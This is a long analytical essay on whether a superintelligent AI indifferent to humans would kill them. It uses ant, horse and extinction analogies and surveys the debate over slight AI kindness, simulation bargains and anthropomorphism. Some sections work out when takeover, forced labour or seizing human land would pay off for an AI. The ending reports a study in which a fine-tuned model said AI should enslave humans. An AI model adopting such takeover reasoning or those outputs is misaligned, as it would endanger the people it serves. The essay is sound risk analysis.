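The best long-term evidence on ants comes from Fiji. Genetic variation within a species preserves traces of its past population size, so researchers can reconstruct old trends from specimens in collections. *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna* (Liu, Sarnat and colleagues, 2025) did this for Fiji's ants, using more than 4,100 specimens from 144 species, according to Mongabay's *Novel DNA research shows massive native ant decline over hundreds of years* (2026). The study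 found that 79 per cent of the species unique to Fiji are in decline. The decline began after people arrived about 3,000 years ago and accelerated in the past 300 years. Species that cope badly with disturbed habitat have suffered most, while recent arrivals are spreading. Nobody settled in Fiji to harm ants. The method can't detect species that died out before anyone collected them, so the true losses may be greater.

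Supporters of the argument can point to the ant colonies people have destroyed, and sceptics to the 20 quadrillion ants still alive. The share of land that people build on largely explains both facts. Towns and cities cover roughly 1 per cent of the land. If ants were spread evenly and building had killed every ant in those areas, the world would have lost about one ant in a hundred. The rest survived because people had no use for the ground they lived in, or used it in ways that left room for ants.

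The anthill shows that killing on a large scale requires no malice, since one real case is enough to prove that. But it doesn't show how far an AI's industry would spread. An AI that needed only a small part of Earth would resemble the builders in Indiana, and most people would live outside the site. If its industry covered the planet, everyone would live inside the site. To choose between these cases, we need estimates of what the AI could build and what it would gain, which we can't get from counting ants.

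A disaster could wipe out thousands of ant species and still leave ants in the world, so the survival of ants as a group is a poor guide to the prospects of a single species like humanity. Like pavement ants, humans live almost everywhere and eat almost anything. But humans are also large animals that breed slowly, like many of the species that have done worst under human expansion. The IUCN classes every other species of great ape as endangered or critically endangered, although many people are fond of them.

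### Other species and what killed them

Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, counted the genera, or groups of closely related species, that have died out in the past 500 years. They found 102, most of them mammals and birds. Only four genera of ray-finned fishes, two of lizards and snakes, and one of amphibians had died out, less than 0.2 per cent of the genera in each group. The extinction of a whole genus is therefore rare, even on a planet that humans dominate. But a genus survives as long as one of its species does, so the count misses a lot of damage. *Slender-billed curlew*, an article on that bird's extinction, reports that 48,646 of the 172,620 species on the Red List in October 2025 (28 per cent) were threatened, although the listed species are not a random sample.

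The three routes by which indifference could kill people all have precedents among other species. On land, habitat loss is usually the main cause of decline, which corresponds to the by-product route. *Consequences of tropical land use for multitrophic biodiversity and ecosystem functioning* reports that turning rainforest into oil palm reduced the number of animal species by 45 per cent and the weight of animals by 52 per cent. In Madagascar, where people have cleared much of the forest, a search between 2002 and 2006 found only 54 per cent of about 60 known species of forest dung beetle, though some of the missing species may be rare rather than extinct.

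People have cleared nearly all of Singapore's original forest. The beetle paper reports documented extinctions on the island for 43 per cent of mammal species, 34 per cent of bird species and 38 per cent of butterfly species. Many of the species that this clearing removed still live elsewhere in Asia, but they would have nowhere else to live if the same thing happened to the whole planet.

People have also spread rats, cats, weeds and ants by ship, often without intending to. The ecologist Sánchez-Bayo told Mongabay that most recorded extinctions of plants and animals have been on islands, where many species exist nowhere else. He named invasive species as a main driver of insect decline. The harm these species do is an indirect by-product of trade, since the traders didn't do the killing themselves.

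Hunting corresponds to the resource route. Sailors and fur hunters killed the last of Steller's sea cow, a huge relative of the manatee, within about 30 years of its discovery in 1741. Hunters in North America shot and netted passenger pigeons by the million, and the last one died in a zoo in 1914. In both cases the animals' atoms were useful to people as meat, and no one with an interest in keeping the species alive could stop the hunting.

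Deliberate eradication, the equivalent of the obstacle route, is much rarer. Its clearest successes are against two viruses, smallpox, which health workers had eliminated from the human population by 1980, and rinderpest, a cattle disease that vets had eliminated by 2011. Both campaigns took decades of organised work against a virus that could persist in few other hosts. Farmers on the Great Plains hated the Rocky Mountain locust, but they probably drove it to extinction by accident, when they ploughed the river valleys where it laid its eggs.

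This pattern supports Christiano's view that industrial by-products are a more plausible danger than the harvesting of bodies. It is weaker evidence about the obstacle route. Sea cows could not organise a defence or build a rival to the hunters, and humans have never had to deal with another species that could. The nearest cases are wars between groups of humans, in which the stronger side is not indifferent to the weaker one and often hates it.

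### Horses, cattle and animals that people like

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, as cars, lorries and tractors took over their work. Most owners had nothing against horses, but they bred fewer because a horse had to eat every day, while a tractor used fuel only when working. The benefit from a horse's labour, *b* in the inequality *c* > *w* + *b*, fell below the cost of its keep.

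Roughly 3 million horses survived because a minority of people kept them for riding, racing or company, even though most people would not have paid for one. If one AI controlled everything, there would be no such minority, so humans would need that AI to value them. The horse would be a more encouraging precedent if many AIs with different goals shared control.

Cattle have survived because they are useful to people. There are about 1.5 billion of them, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in Poland in 1627. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people keep cows largely because nobody can yet take one apart and reassemble it into something more useful. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, he expects cattle numbers might fall as horse numbers did. Large numbers also don't guarantee good lives. Farmers decide where cattle live, when they breed and when they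 die. Humans in that position would be disempowered, though not extinct.

Some people admire red wood ants, which build large mounds in European forests. These ants are near threatened on the Red List, and *Challenges and a call to action for protecting European red wood ants* reports that countries do not agree on which of the species to include in their national lists. Ireland has no red list covering ants, although every red wood ant species there urgently needs protection. A species gets some protection when a few people value it, but those people also need enough influence to change what others do.

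### Whether anyone would trade with ants

When somebody suggests that a superintelligence might trade with humans instead of killing them, a common reply is that we don't trade with ants. In an essay with that title, Katja Grace (2023) of the research group AI Impacts argues that this reply depends on a mistaken explanation, that ants have nothing we want or nothing we couldn't take by force. But ants could clean the insides of pipes, inspect the foundations of houses, carry glue to cracks in hard-to-reach places and chase other insects off crops. We can kill ants and take their soil, but we could get almost none of this work from them by force.

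Grace estimates what it might cost to hire ants as cleaners. A million ants would eat about 2 kg of food a day, which costs around $3 as sugar, and she rounds the wage up to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5 kg animal in about three weeks, or roughly 70 g a day. She guesses that less than 50 g of crumbs fall on the floor of a small cafeteria each day. The colony could therefore clean the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour.

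Grace may even set the ants' wage too high. She assumes each ant eats 2 mg a day, but dividing Schultheiss and colleagues' total weight of ants by their total number gives an average dry weight of about 1.2 mg. However, she leaves out the costs of supervising the ants and keeping them out of the kitchen, which would make them more expensive to employ. Neither correction affects her main point that ants could do work worth more than their food.

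She concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. We can't explain what we want or that we would give them something in return, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. Trade could start with very little language. If ants could understand that we would put a plate of honey in the garden if they left the house, both sides would gain.

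Farmers have used ants without talking to them. Fajemisin and colleagues note that farmers in Asia have used weaver ants against orchard pests for centuries. The farmer benefits because the ants hunt insects, as they would anyway. This gives the farmer a reason to keep the ants alive, although it isn't trade, because the ants don't agree to anything. It also supports Grace's claim that ant labour has value when people can direct it.

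An AI could easily communicate with humans, so the obstacle that prevents trade with ants would be absent. But Grace acknowledges that ants can still do many things that humans can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything that humans can. She expects that humans might remain useful in a range of niches for some time after AI becomes very powerful. If so, *b* would be above zero during a takeover and for a while afterwards. She doesn't try to show that it would stay above the cost of sparing people.

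### When comparative advantage protects the weaker side

Ricardo's law of comparative advantage seems to offer more lasting protection than niche skills. Suppose a human settlement can produce 10 crates of food or make 10 repairs a day, while the AI can produce 1,000 crates or make 100 repairs. The AI gives up 10 crates for each repair it makes, but the humans give up only 1.

Now suppose the humans do 10 repairs and the AI gives them 5 crates for each. The humans finish the day with 50 crates instead of the 10 they could have grown. The AI gives up 50 crates, but doing the repairs itself would have meant growing 100 fewer, so it is 50 crates better off. Both sides gain, even though the AI is ten times better at repairs and a hundred times better at growing food.

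A powerful AI would have options besides the two compared so far, trading with the humans and leaving them alone. If the humans need 10 crates a day to stay alive, it could force them to do the repairs and give them only those 10, for a gain of 90 crates a day. It could also take their land and use it for something else. The table shows the AI's daily gain from each option, in crates, under different conditions.

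| Conditions | Trade | Forced labour | Taking the land | Best for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land is worth 20, force is free | 50 | 90 | 20 | Forced labour |
| Land is worth 200, force is free | 50 | 90 | 200 | Taking the land |
| Land is worth 20, force costs 60 a day | 50 | 30 | −40 | Trade |
| Land is worth 20, force is free, machines do repairs for 0.2 crates each | Under 10 | 0 | 20 | Taking the land |

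Trade is the best option only in the row where force takes a lot of resources. The humans are safe there because they can resist, run away, sabotage the work or do it badly, and the law of comparative advantage then gives the AI a reason to pay them. Under premise 1, the AI can override resistance. If it can do so with few resources, it can take their property and labour.

The last row covers upkeep. Once machines can do a repair for a fifth of a crate, 10 repairs by humans are worth at most 2 crates, which is less than the humans need to eat. Their comparative advantage is now in growing food, so they would do better to grow it and buy repairs. But they can grow only 10 crates a day, and they need all of them. The AI can gain almost nothing from trading with them and would gain more from having their land. The law of comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade but not a living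 wage, and horses lost their jobs when their work was no longer worth the hay they ate.

Soares gives a more violent version of the same reply, in which an AI rearranges a person's atoms into a better trading partner, perhaps even a drone that asks for no payment. The drone is a good answer to the hope that human labour will always be worth buying. The atoms matter less, because the AI could build its drones from almost anything else. Being replaced would therefore not by itself kill people. They would die if the AI also wanted the land, energy or safety that it gave up by leaving them alone.

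Whether trade protects anyone depends on the same quantities as before. If sparing humans means a month's delay for an AI that can reach billions of galaxies, *b* only has to be worth one part in 60 billion. Ordinary labour would hardly be worth even that, since 8 billion people could add very little to the output of a star. Something that only humans can supply, such as information about how a civilisation arose, might be worth more, although the AI could perhaps record it and then do without us.

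### Where humans differ from ants

Humans would be worse off with a superintelligence than ants are with humans, for several reasons. One is that people depend on ants and can't replace them. Schultheiss and colleagues cite estimates that ants dig up as much as 13 tonnes of soil per hectare each year, and ants also spread seeds and eat pests. A government that killed every ant would damage its own farms and forests. People have no technology that could take over the work of whole ecosystems, so self-interest limits how much of the living world they can destroy. An AI that ran on sunlight or fusion and made its own parts would need neither soil nor harvests. It would have this limit only while it still depended on human industry, which depends on people who have to eat.

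Humans also have limited power over ants. They have carried at least 147 ant species outside their native range, according to *Control of pest ants by pathogenic fungi*, and four of these are among the world's 100 worst invasive species. One of the four, the red imported fire ant, still occupies much of the southern United States despite decades of baits and poisons. Ants have therefore survived human hostility as well as indifference. Their survival of hostility suggests that humans are bad at exterminating them, and a superintelligence that set out to exterminate humans might not have the same limitation.

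Recovery would also be harder for humans. The ants that returned to the plots in Indiana could have come from other colonies nearby. Humans have no population on another planet that could resettle Earth.

Humans also have some advantages over ants, because they can understand a warning, move out of the way and make promises. A builder who could empty an anthill by asking the ants to leave would probably ask, since asking would be quick and free. But humans are also a threat because they can talk and plan. Speech therefore makes humans easier to spare when their deaths would be a by-product of the AI's project, but riskier to spare when they are an obstacle to it. Which effect is larger probably depends on how secure the AI already is. Human plans could ruin an AI that doesn't yet have control, but once it does, it might only need to ask people to move.

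The most important difference for premise 2 is that humans make the AI, whereas ants had no influence on what people want. Developers choose what to train an AI to do, test it, and can discard a version they don't like. They also train today's language models on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it written on the assumption that human lives matter. This doesn't guarantee that a superintelligence would share that view. But an AI's indifference to humans is a prediction about how its training will turn out, not something we can already observe, as we can with builders and ants.

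## Whether a slight concern for humans would be enough to save them

By letting people live, an AI that could reach other galaxies might lose only about one part in 60 billion of everything it could ever have. With a loss (*c*) this small, the argument works only if premises 2 and 5 hold almost exactly. The AI must place almost no value on human survival (*w*) and gain almost nothing else from sparing people (*b*).

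Christiano and Soares argued about *w* in several long comment exchanges, and others joined the dispute in September 2024, after Yudkowsky's essay about sunlight. Both men accept that a tiny concern of the right kind could be enough. Soares grants that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on giving existing weak beings what they want, in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. They disagree about how likely an AI is to have such a concern and whether it would keep real people alive.

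### Why an AI might care a little

Christiano measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would spend helping existing weaker beings get what they want. He is interested in kindness so slight that the agent would make a trivial effort but no real sacrifice. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. He thinks most societies would spend far more than that preserving the environment, helping aliens, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods that hardly anyone believes in.

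He also thinks humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to the wishes of weaker creatures. So anyone who is sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth is predicting that it will be a million times less kind than humans, the one intelligent species we can examine.

Christiano's other argument is that preferences form messily, so a mind with many unrelated preferences has many chances to end up with one that favours the people who made it. If a mind has 5,000 independent preferences, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of favouring humans, the chance that at least one does is over 99 per cent. But if a single training process shapes them all in the same way, that chance could stay close to one in a thousand. Christiano acknowledges that the argument is stronger the less the preferences are correlated, and nobody knows how correlated an AI's preferences would be.

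Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a series of accidents, of which Christiano counts about ten. For example, our ancestors had to trade favours, could not keep exact track of who owed what, and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano thinks this list makes kindness in other minds more likely, not less. If ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, other minds will probably have their own such influences, and it would be strange if none of them had any effect. This is a good reply if the ten are separate, but most of them come from living in groups of rough equals, which an AI might never have done.

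Christiano's reasons to think AI systems might be kind include that they are trained to imitate humans, many of whom are kind, and that being kind to humans is a good strategy during training. He finds one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped humans before they were clever enough to work out when kindness benefits them, whereas developers will keep training AI systems as the systems become clever. Enough training on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually remove it. He doubts that kindness would be much of a handicap in practice.

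Human kindness is evidence from only one species, so we can't use it to determine how common kindness is among possible minds. But it is a reason to doubt anyone who is almost certain that an AI would have none.

### Whether it would care in the right way

Soares argues that making an AI care even a tiny bit about humans, in a way that survives great capability and reflection, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. In a question-and-answer session published as *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, Yudkowsky compared the task to building a computer that usually runs an old operating system but runs Windows 11 a tiny fraction of the time. You would still have to write all of Windows 11.

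The comparison is fair if the AI has to contain a full account of what is good for people, but letting people live may require much less. Christiano also expects that the concern could arise by accident, as he thinks it did in humans, without engineers writing it on purpose. The difficulty of writing something deliberately is a poor guide to how often it appears by accident.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a more detailed case on their book's website, under *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* It rests on the fragility of value, the idea that leaving one important thing out of an otherwise good set of values can ruin the result. They repeat an example from a 2009 essay by Yudkowsky, in which a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this to happen, but use it to distinguish weakly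 held values from missing ones. An AI with all human values at a very low weight would set aside a small, good future for us, while one with only some of those values might give us nothing we would want.

They then suppose that an AI does spend a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", and list ways this could go wrong. It might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity dies the first time somebody wishes for it. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

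These cases are good reasons to doubt that slight concern would lead to a good future, but weaker reasons to expect extinction, because everyone dies in only some of them. People survive in the endlessly repeated day, and they survive under the values of the 2020s, though disempowered. Yudkowsky and Soares call the cases illustrations and expect that the AI would never acquire the concern in the first place.

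In the sunlight essay, Yudkowsky observes that if Bernard Arnault spent his $170 billion on random things at $77 each, he would run out of money after fewer than three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. An AI with many small, arbitrary preferences could likewise have none for human survival. However, humans are not a random item, because, as Christiano says, they would be the civilisation that created the AI and that it had dealt with from the start.

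### Replacing people with something better

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something resembling humans. He expects it to satisfy that concern with an optimised copy, and he counts this as killing us. He compares the AI to people who want to preserve nature. With unlimited power, they might also end the suffering of wild animals, and the result would differ greatly from the nature they set out to preserve. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even keen conservationists might remove the mosquitoes that kill children.

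An AI that set aside a billionth of its resources for humans might still find a use for those resources that it liked better than leaving us as we are. Similarly, Soares says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures capable of friendship.

Christiano replies that most people who try to help a creature would notice if it hated the help, and would then try something else. Humans can say they don't want to be killed or rebuilt. An AI that cared about what existing people want would have to take this into account, though an AI that merely liked having humanlike things around would not. The exchange made Soares somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI might keep existing humans and warp them to suit its preferences, instead of killing them.

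Oliver Habryka, another participant, doubts that an AI's concern for existing beings would last, even if the AI began with it. He compares it to caring about the gods, which people stopped doing because they came to think the idea didn't describe anything real, not because they decided to be cruel to them. A superintelligence might similarly conclude that "what existing humans want" is a confused idea and care about something else. Greenblatt objects that the same reasoning seems to imply that humans who thought for long enough would choose to end humanity, which he finds implausible. This is a good objection to the claim that all minds would drop the concern, but it applies less to an AI whose concern was weak and odd from the beginning.

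Another proposal, from Vladimir Nesov, avoids the question of what humans want. He suggested that the simplest form of this kindness is non-intervention. The AI would treat a person and their surroundings as a closed system, give it a fixed allowance of computing power, and let it run. The AI would only have to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist, without valuing humans in particular. It would have no reason to improve us, which answers the worry about replacements.

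It is hard to decide where the boundary lies. An AI that never touched a human body could still kill everyone by blocking the Sun or heating the oceans, so the boundary would have to include sunlight and a liveable climate. It would also have to exclude bacteria and most insects, or the AI could hardly build anything. And a strict rule of non-intervention would let humans build a rival superintelligence, which gives the AI a reason to break the rule.

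### How well slight kindness has worked so far

Several participants in the 2024 discussion thought Christiano was too generous to humans. One pointed out that people may spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but spend far more on eating them. Another said that people have often shown no kindness towards outsiders, and that an AI that copied human attitudes could copy any of them.

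Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans taking land from Native Americans because the land was worth more to them than peaceful trade. Some Europeans objected, but they had too little influence to stop it.

These cases show that slight concern does not prevent killing or seizure when the gain is substantial. Christiano agrees, saying that people kill cows because it meaningfully helps them achieve other goals. His claim covers only cases where the gain is negligible. Unlike the colonists, who gained a continent, a patient AI with access to billions of galaxies might gain only a month by killing humans.

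But the objection does show that we should measure *w* as the AI's concern for humans minus any preferences that conflict with it. If an AI valued human survival at a billionth of everything it could have, and valued turning Earth in particular into a data centre at two billionths, it would build the data centre.

### Who else might pay

An AI with no concern for humans might still spare them if it expected something in return. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes that a superintelligence will ignore human interests, but argues that this, even combined with vastly greater strength, is "not enough to guarantee catastrophe". It considers four cases, each worse for humans than the last. In the first, humans can credibly punish the AI. In the second, the AI is too strong to punish but competes with rivals for what humans produce. In the third, it has no rivals, and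 in the fourth, it also has no long-term stake in humanity's future. As with the horses, competition for human output protects people only while that output is worth more than their upkeep.

Other proposals look for a buyer outside Earth. The simplest involves aliens:

1. The AI expands into space and expects that it may one day meet an advanced civilisation.
2. Some aliens might want humans to exist, and might own things that the AI wants.
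3. The AI therefore keeps humans, or scans of their brains, in order to sell them.

Soares considers the sale of human scans to aliens plausible. Scans are easier to store than people, so the aliens would have to pay enough extra for living humans to cover the difference in storage costs.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, sets out a scheme based on simulations. Versions of the idea go back at least to 2007. It works like this:

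1. Suppose a civilisation like ours builds a superintelligence that shares its aims. It uses a small part of its resources to run many realistic simulations of societies that are about to build AI.
2. In some simulations, a misaligned AI takes over. If it promptly changes its own code so that it can never harm humans, and leaves them free on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators reward it with ten real planets. If not, the most it can expect is a server to run on.
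3. A misaligned AI that takes over in the real world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations, so it has to allow for the possibility.

Let *q* be the probability the AI assigns to being in such a simulation. If it spares humans, it gains ten planets with probability *q* and loses one with probability 1 − *q*. It should spare them if 10*q* > 1 − *q*, that is, if *q* is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

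Ten planets would be far too little if the AI also lost time. It would lose about a quarter of a galaxy for a month's delay, based on Ord's figure of three galaxies a year. Matolcsi recognises the problem and says the simulators should offer more than the AI expects to lose. He estimates the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in a hundred million, even if aliens are expanding towards us.

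Another proposal doesn't rely on simulations. An AI that wants paperclips might suppose that the universe contains many distant agents that reason much as it does. Disregarding their values would then be evidence that they will disregard paperclips, while making a small concession to their values would be evidence that they will make one to paperclips, even though they never communicate. Supporters call this evidential cooperation in large worlds. Christiano thinks it would be enough to make an AI care very slightly about anything that matters a great deal to evolved civilisations. Soares says it has seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has looked at it closely. The argument works only on an AI that chooses acts based on what they are evidence of as well as what they cause.

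Soares replies to all these proposals that somebody still has to give the AI something it wants in return. A distant benefactor would have many other uses for its resources, and Soares asks why it should choose humans over giant gold obelisks. If it wanted to help living beings, it could do so using fewer resources where it didn't have to outbid a hostile superintelligence.

He also doubts that the successful civilisations would have enough resources to do it. If our success depended on 75 coin tosses all coming up heads, only one world in 4 × 10²² would succeed. With 20 billion reachable galaxies of about 100 billion stars each, a successful world could offer each failed one about a twentieth of a star. Matolcsi replies that the AI should consider how often civilisations roughly like ours succeed, and that their odds could be much better than ours are from our present position. He adds that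 the plan needs only a few willing donors, and promises to be one if he can.

Matolcsi admits that the AI might imagine so many possible simulators, with such different wishes, that it ignores them all. This resembles an old objection to Pascal's wager, that a different god might reward the opposite behaviour. The AI might also give the idea no weight. These proposals could work on an AI that doesn't care about people, but only if it holds particular views about probability and decision-making, and we have little idea whether it would. Still, *c* may be tiny, so even a small chance of reward could matter.

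### A worked example

Suppose an AI has taken over, is in no hurry and has no rivals. Let everything it could ever obtain be worth 1 to it. Sparing humans has three drawbacks, which are easiest to compare in trillionths:

- A month's delay costs 17 trillionths.
- Guarding against humans costs 1 trillionth, which is more than Christiano thinks necessary.
- If humans still have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing serious trouble, and that means losing 1 per cent of everything, the expected loss is another 10 trillionths.

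The total is 28 trillionths, or about one part in 36 billion. With no outside payment, sparing people is the better choice if *w* is above that threshold. A concern of one billionth is about 36 times the threshold, while a concern of one trillionth is far below it. This fits Christiano's remark that at a trillionth it matters whether people would accept survival as stored minds, while at a billionth he doesn't think they have to die at all.

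If there is also a 1 per cent chance that somebody will reward the AI with something worth a billionth of everything, the expected reward is 10 trillionths, so *w* only has to be above 18. If the chance is 3 per cent, the expected reward is 30 trillionths, and even a wholly indifferent AI does better by sparing people.

People can easily misjudge how much an AI would have to care about humans to spare them. A reader of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research imagined an AI that loses 1 point for every human it kills and gains 1,000 points from each star it uses. Killing 8 billion people would lose it as many points as it gains from 8 million stars, and the reader concluded that it would slow its expansion to avoid this. But a month's delay would lose it about 25 billion stars, so on these figures the AI would wait only 14 minutes. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person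 at about three stars.

### When slight concern is not enough

The worked example assumes favourable conditions. The table shows what happens when those conditions change, for an AI that gives human survival one billionth of the total weight in its goals.

| Situation | What the AI gives up by sparing people | Is a concern of one billionth enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient, secure and without rivals | 1 part in 36 billion | Yes |
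| Values results 1 per cent less for each year of delay | 1 part in 1,200 | No |
| Has only just taken over, and surviving humans have a 1-in-1,000 chance of overthrowing it | 1 part in 1,000 | No |
| Has one equal rival, both double their industry weekly, and it pauses for a month | 9 parts in 10 | No |
| Keeps people only as uploads | 1 part in a trillion | Yes, but their bodies die |

The race is the worst case, because the AI's share of the total drops from 1/2 to about 1/21. Greenblatt thinks a concern of more than a thousandth would probably overcome most of the reasons a slight one fails. That much concern would be just enough for the impatient AI in the table, but far too little for the one in the race.

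Greenblatt points out that an AI's impatience partly offsets the danger it creates. An impatient AI gains less from a takeover that takes years to prepare, and has more reason to accept a deal humans offer now.

Competition could also erode AIs' concern for humans. In the 2024 discussion, one participant argued that AI systems will build further AI systems, and that those best at seizing resources will multiply. After enough generations, few would still have a fondness for humans that didn't help them compete. Greenblatt answered that an AI that wants power in the long run can compete as hard as any other and keep a small concern to act on later. The concern would then survive, but humans would not live to benefit from it if the competition boiled the oceans first. Greenblatt is fairly optimistic that the AIs would reach an agreement before that happened.

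Even an AI that could easily spare people might never get round to it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities largely unrelated to their main work, because each one takes some attention and organising. He considers this failure possible but unlikely in an AI. An AI whose industry was about to cover the planet would at least find it hard to overlook what would happen to the inhabitants.

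An AI could also satisfy a slight concern for humans without saving much that people value. If it cares only that humans survive, it might shelter them and ruin the planet. It would preserve Earth only if it also cared about where people live or what they want, or if sheltering them turned out to be harder than preserving the planet.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more hopeful about life after a takeover. It predicts that an AI that endorsed human welfare even slightly would probably leave people alive and well on modest resources, though permanently without control of their future. This assumes that sparing people uses some of the AI's matter or computing power but does not slow its technological progress. The post places the remaining danger of extinction in the transitional period, while the AI is still fighting for control. Slight concern offers little protection then,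 because the AI could sacrifice far more than a billionth of its goals by holding back a weapon.

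## Which motives it is a mistake to read into machines

Whether an AI would care about humans, hate them or do neither depends on where its motives come from. In the chapter that contains the atoms sentence, Yudkowsky warns against trying to settle this by imagining ourselves in the machine's place, as most people do. His warning explains why he wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves us.

### The monster on the magazine cover

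People are good at predicting one another because they can use their own minds as a model. Yudkowsky explains that this works because complex mental machinery must be nearly universal within a species. If a complex trait needed ten genes and half the population carried each one, only one person in 1,024 would have the whole trait, so natural selection could hardly favour it. Anger, fear and joy occur in every known culture, and the only powerful intelligences our ancestors met were other humans, who felt them too.

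The habit fails when the other mind has a different origin. Covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. An alien with its own evolutionary history would have no reason to desire her. Yudkowsky doubts that the artist thought about the alien's mind. The artist found the woman attractive and treated this as a fact about her that anyone would notice.

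It is a mistake to expect a superintelligence to discover kindness and rewrite itself to be kind, since its present goals might give it no reason to. It would be the same mistake to expect advanced aliens to discover how soft human skin is and re-engineer themselves to like it. An alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want to like soft skin.

People who know that a machine isn't human can still read human motives into it. Yudkowsky describes a 1996 experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil gave people stories about God, such as one in which he saves someone from drowning. The readers firmly believed that God can be in several places at once, but they retold the stories as if he were in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of Earth, and humanised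 it too, though less. The experiment was about attention and location, not motives, so it supports Yudkowsky's point only indirectly.

In a blog post, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Eliezer Yudkowsky pictures a map of all possible minds on which humanity is a tiny dot. He thinks two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, and he concludes that we should avoid claiming either that all minds do something or that none do. Someone who is sure that any superintelligence would be kind, or that any would be cruel, is probably generalizing from human minds.

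Yudkowsky applies this rule to pessimists as well. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but the future won't necessarily be full of them, because the superintelligence may not want to bake any. One of his examples of this fallacy is the argument that we should not build an AI because it could wipe out humanity. Premise 1 is also only about ability.

By the same standard, the claim that a machine would be indifferent to humans needs a defence. Developers don't choose a machine's motives at random, so it isn't enough to point out that most possible motives have nothing to do with humans. Yudkowsky's warning removes bad reasons for expecting kindness or malice, but it doesn't make indifference likely.

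### The drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker writes that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, despots and serial killers exist because natural selection shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in humans, and an intelligent system need not have similar circuits. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, has long said much the same. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that people seek dominance because of how our species evolved, and that intelligence does not produce this drive by itself.

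It would be a mistake to assume that a machine wants revenge or enjoys giving orders. The atoms argument depends on neither motive, only on instrumental goals. In an example from MIRI, an AI with the goal of moving a ball up a hill treats a person in its path as an obstacle, just as it would a wall.

The objection still removes one common reason for expecting an AI to seek power, which is that ambitious humans usually do. Defenders of the argument must instead show that AI systems will have goals that power would help them achieve, and that these goals will be broad enough in scope for human land or lives to matter.

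### Whether single-mindedness is a human trait too

A critic could apply Yudkowsky's warning to the paperclip maximiser itself. Few real people would give up everything for one aim, but many fictional characters do, such as Captain Ahab, and the maximiser may be just another of them.

MIRI's example of Stockfish shows that single-mindedness does not require human psychology. Stockfish never goes easy on an opponent out of fairness or mercy, and it immediately changes its plans when something blocks them. But programmers built it to pursue checkmate, while modern AI systems get their goals from training, so a chess program is a poor guide to what those systems would pursue.

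MIRI has a better argument, based on long tasks. Over months of work, plans go wrong in ways nobody foresaw, and only a system that keeps returning to its objective will finish. MIRI pointed out in 2025 that people who thought ChatGPT lacked goals also noticed it was bad at long projects, and suggested that the two observations were connected. Developers want systems that can complete long projects, so they will train for persistence.

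This is a good reason to expect persistence, but a persistent worker need not have an endless goal. A builder may overcome every difficulty in finishing a house and then stop. The atoms argument applies only to an AI that still has a use for more matter and energy after its assigned work is done, or whose work is so large that it requires the resources humans live on. People who assume without further argument that a persistent AI will be a maximiser may well be imagining an obsessive like Captain Ahab.

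Yudkowsky called the division of a mind into capability and motive "a useful slice but an anthropomorphic one". He preferred to speak of optimisation processes, which steer the world towards particular outcomes. Evolution is one such process, and biologists before the 1960s often wrongly expected it to produce kind outcomes because they would have chosen those outcomes themselves.

### Models that learn from human writing

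Yudkowsky wrote this years before anyone trained a large language model. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that real AI systems will occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds. They learn mostly from human-written text, and he thinks the processes they use are fairly similar to ours. The warning against anthropomorphism is strongest when all we know about a mind is that it is intelligent, and we know much more than that about a language model.

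But human writing contains every human motive. To predict the next word in a novel, a model has to learn how murderers talk as well as how nurses do. If Pope is right about the small corner, that corner includes hatred too. Pinker's point about testosterone is also less reassuring, because a machine without the hormone can still learn from the writing of humans, who have it.

The clearest evidence comes from work on emergent misalignment, in which narrow bad training makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 and later published a version in Nature. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes computer code with security holes and doesn't tell the user. They then asked it open questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned. For example,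 it wrote that AI should enslave humans and gave users dangerous advice. The original model produced no such answers.

In a control experiment, the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, and the same code had almost no such effect. This suggests that the effect came from the model learning something about the kind of character who would secretly sabotage a user's program.

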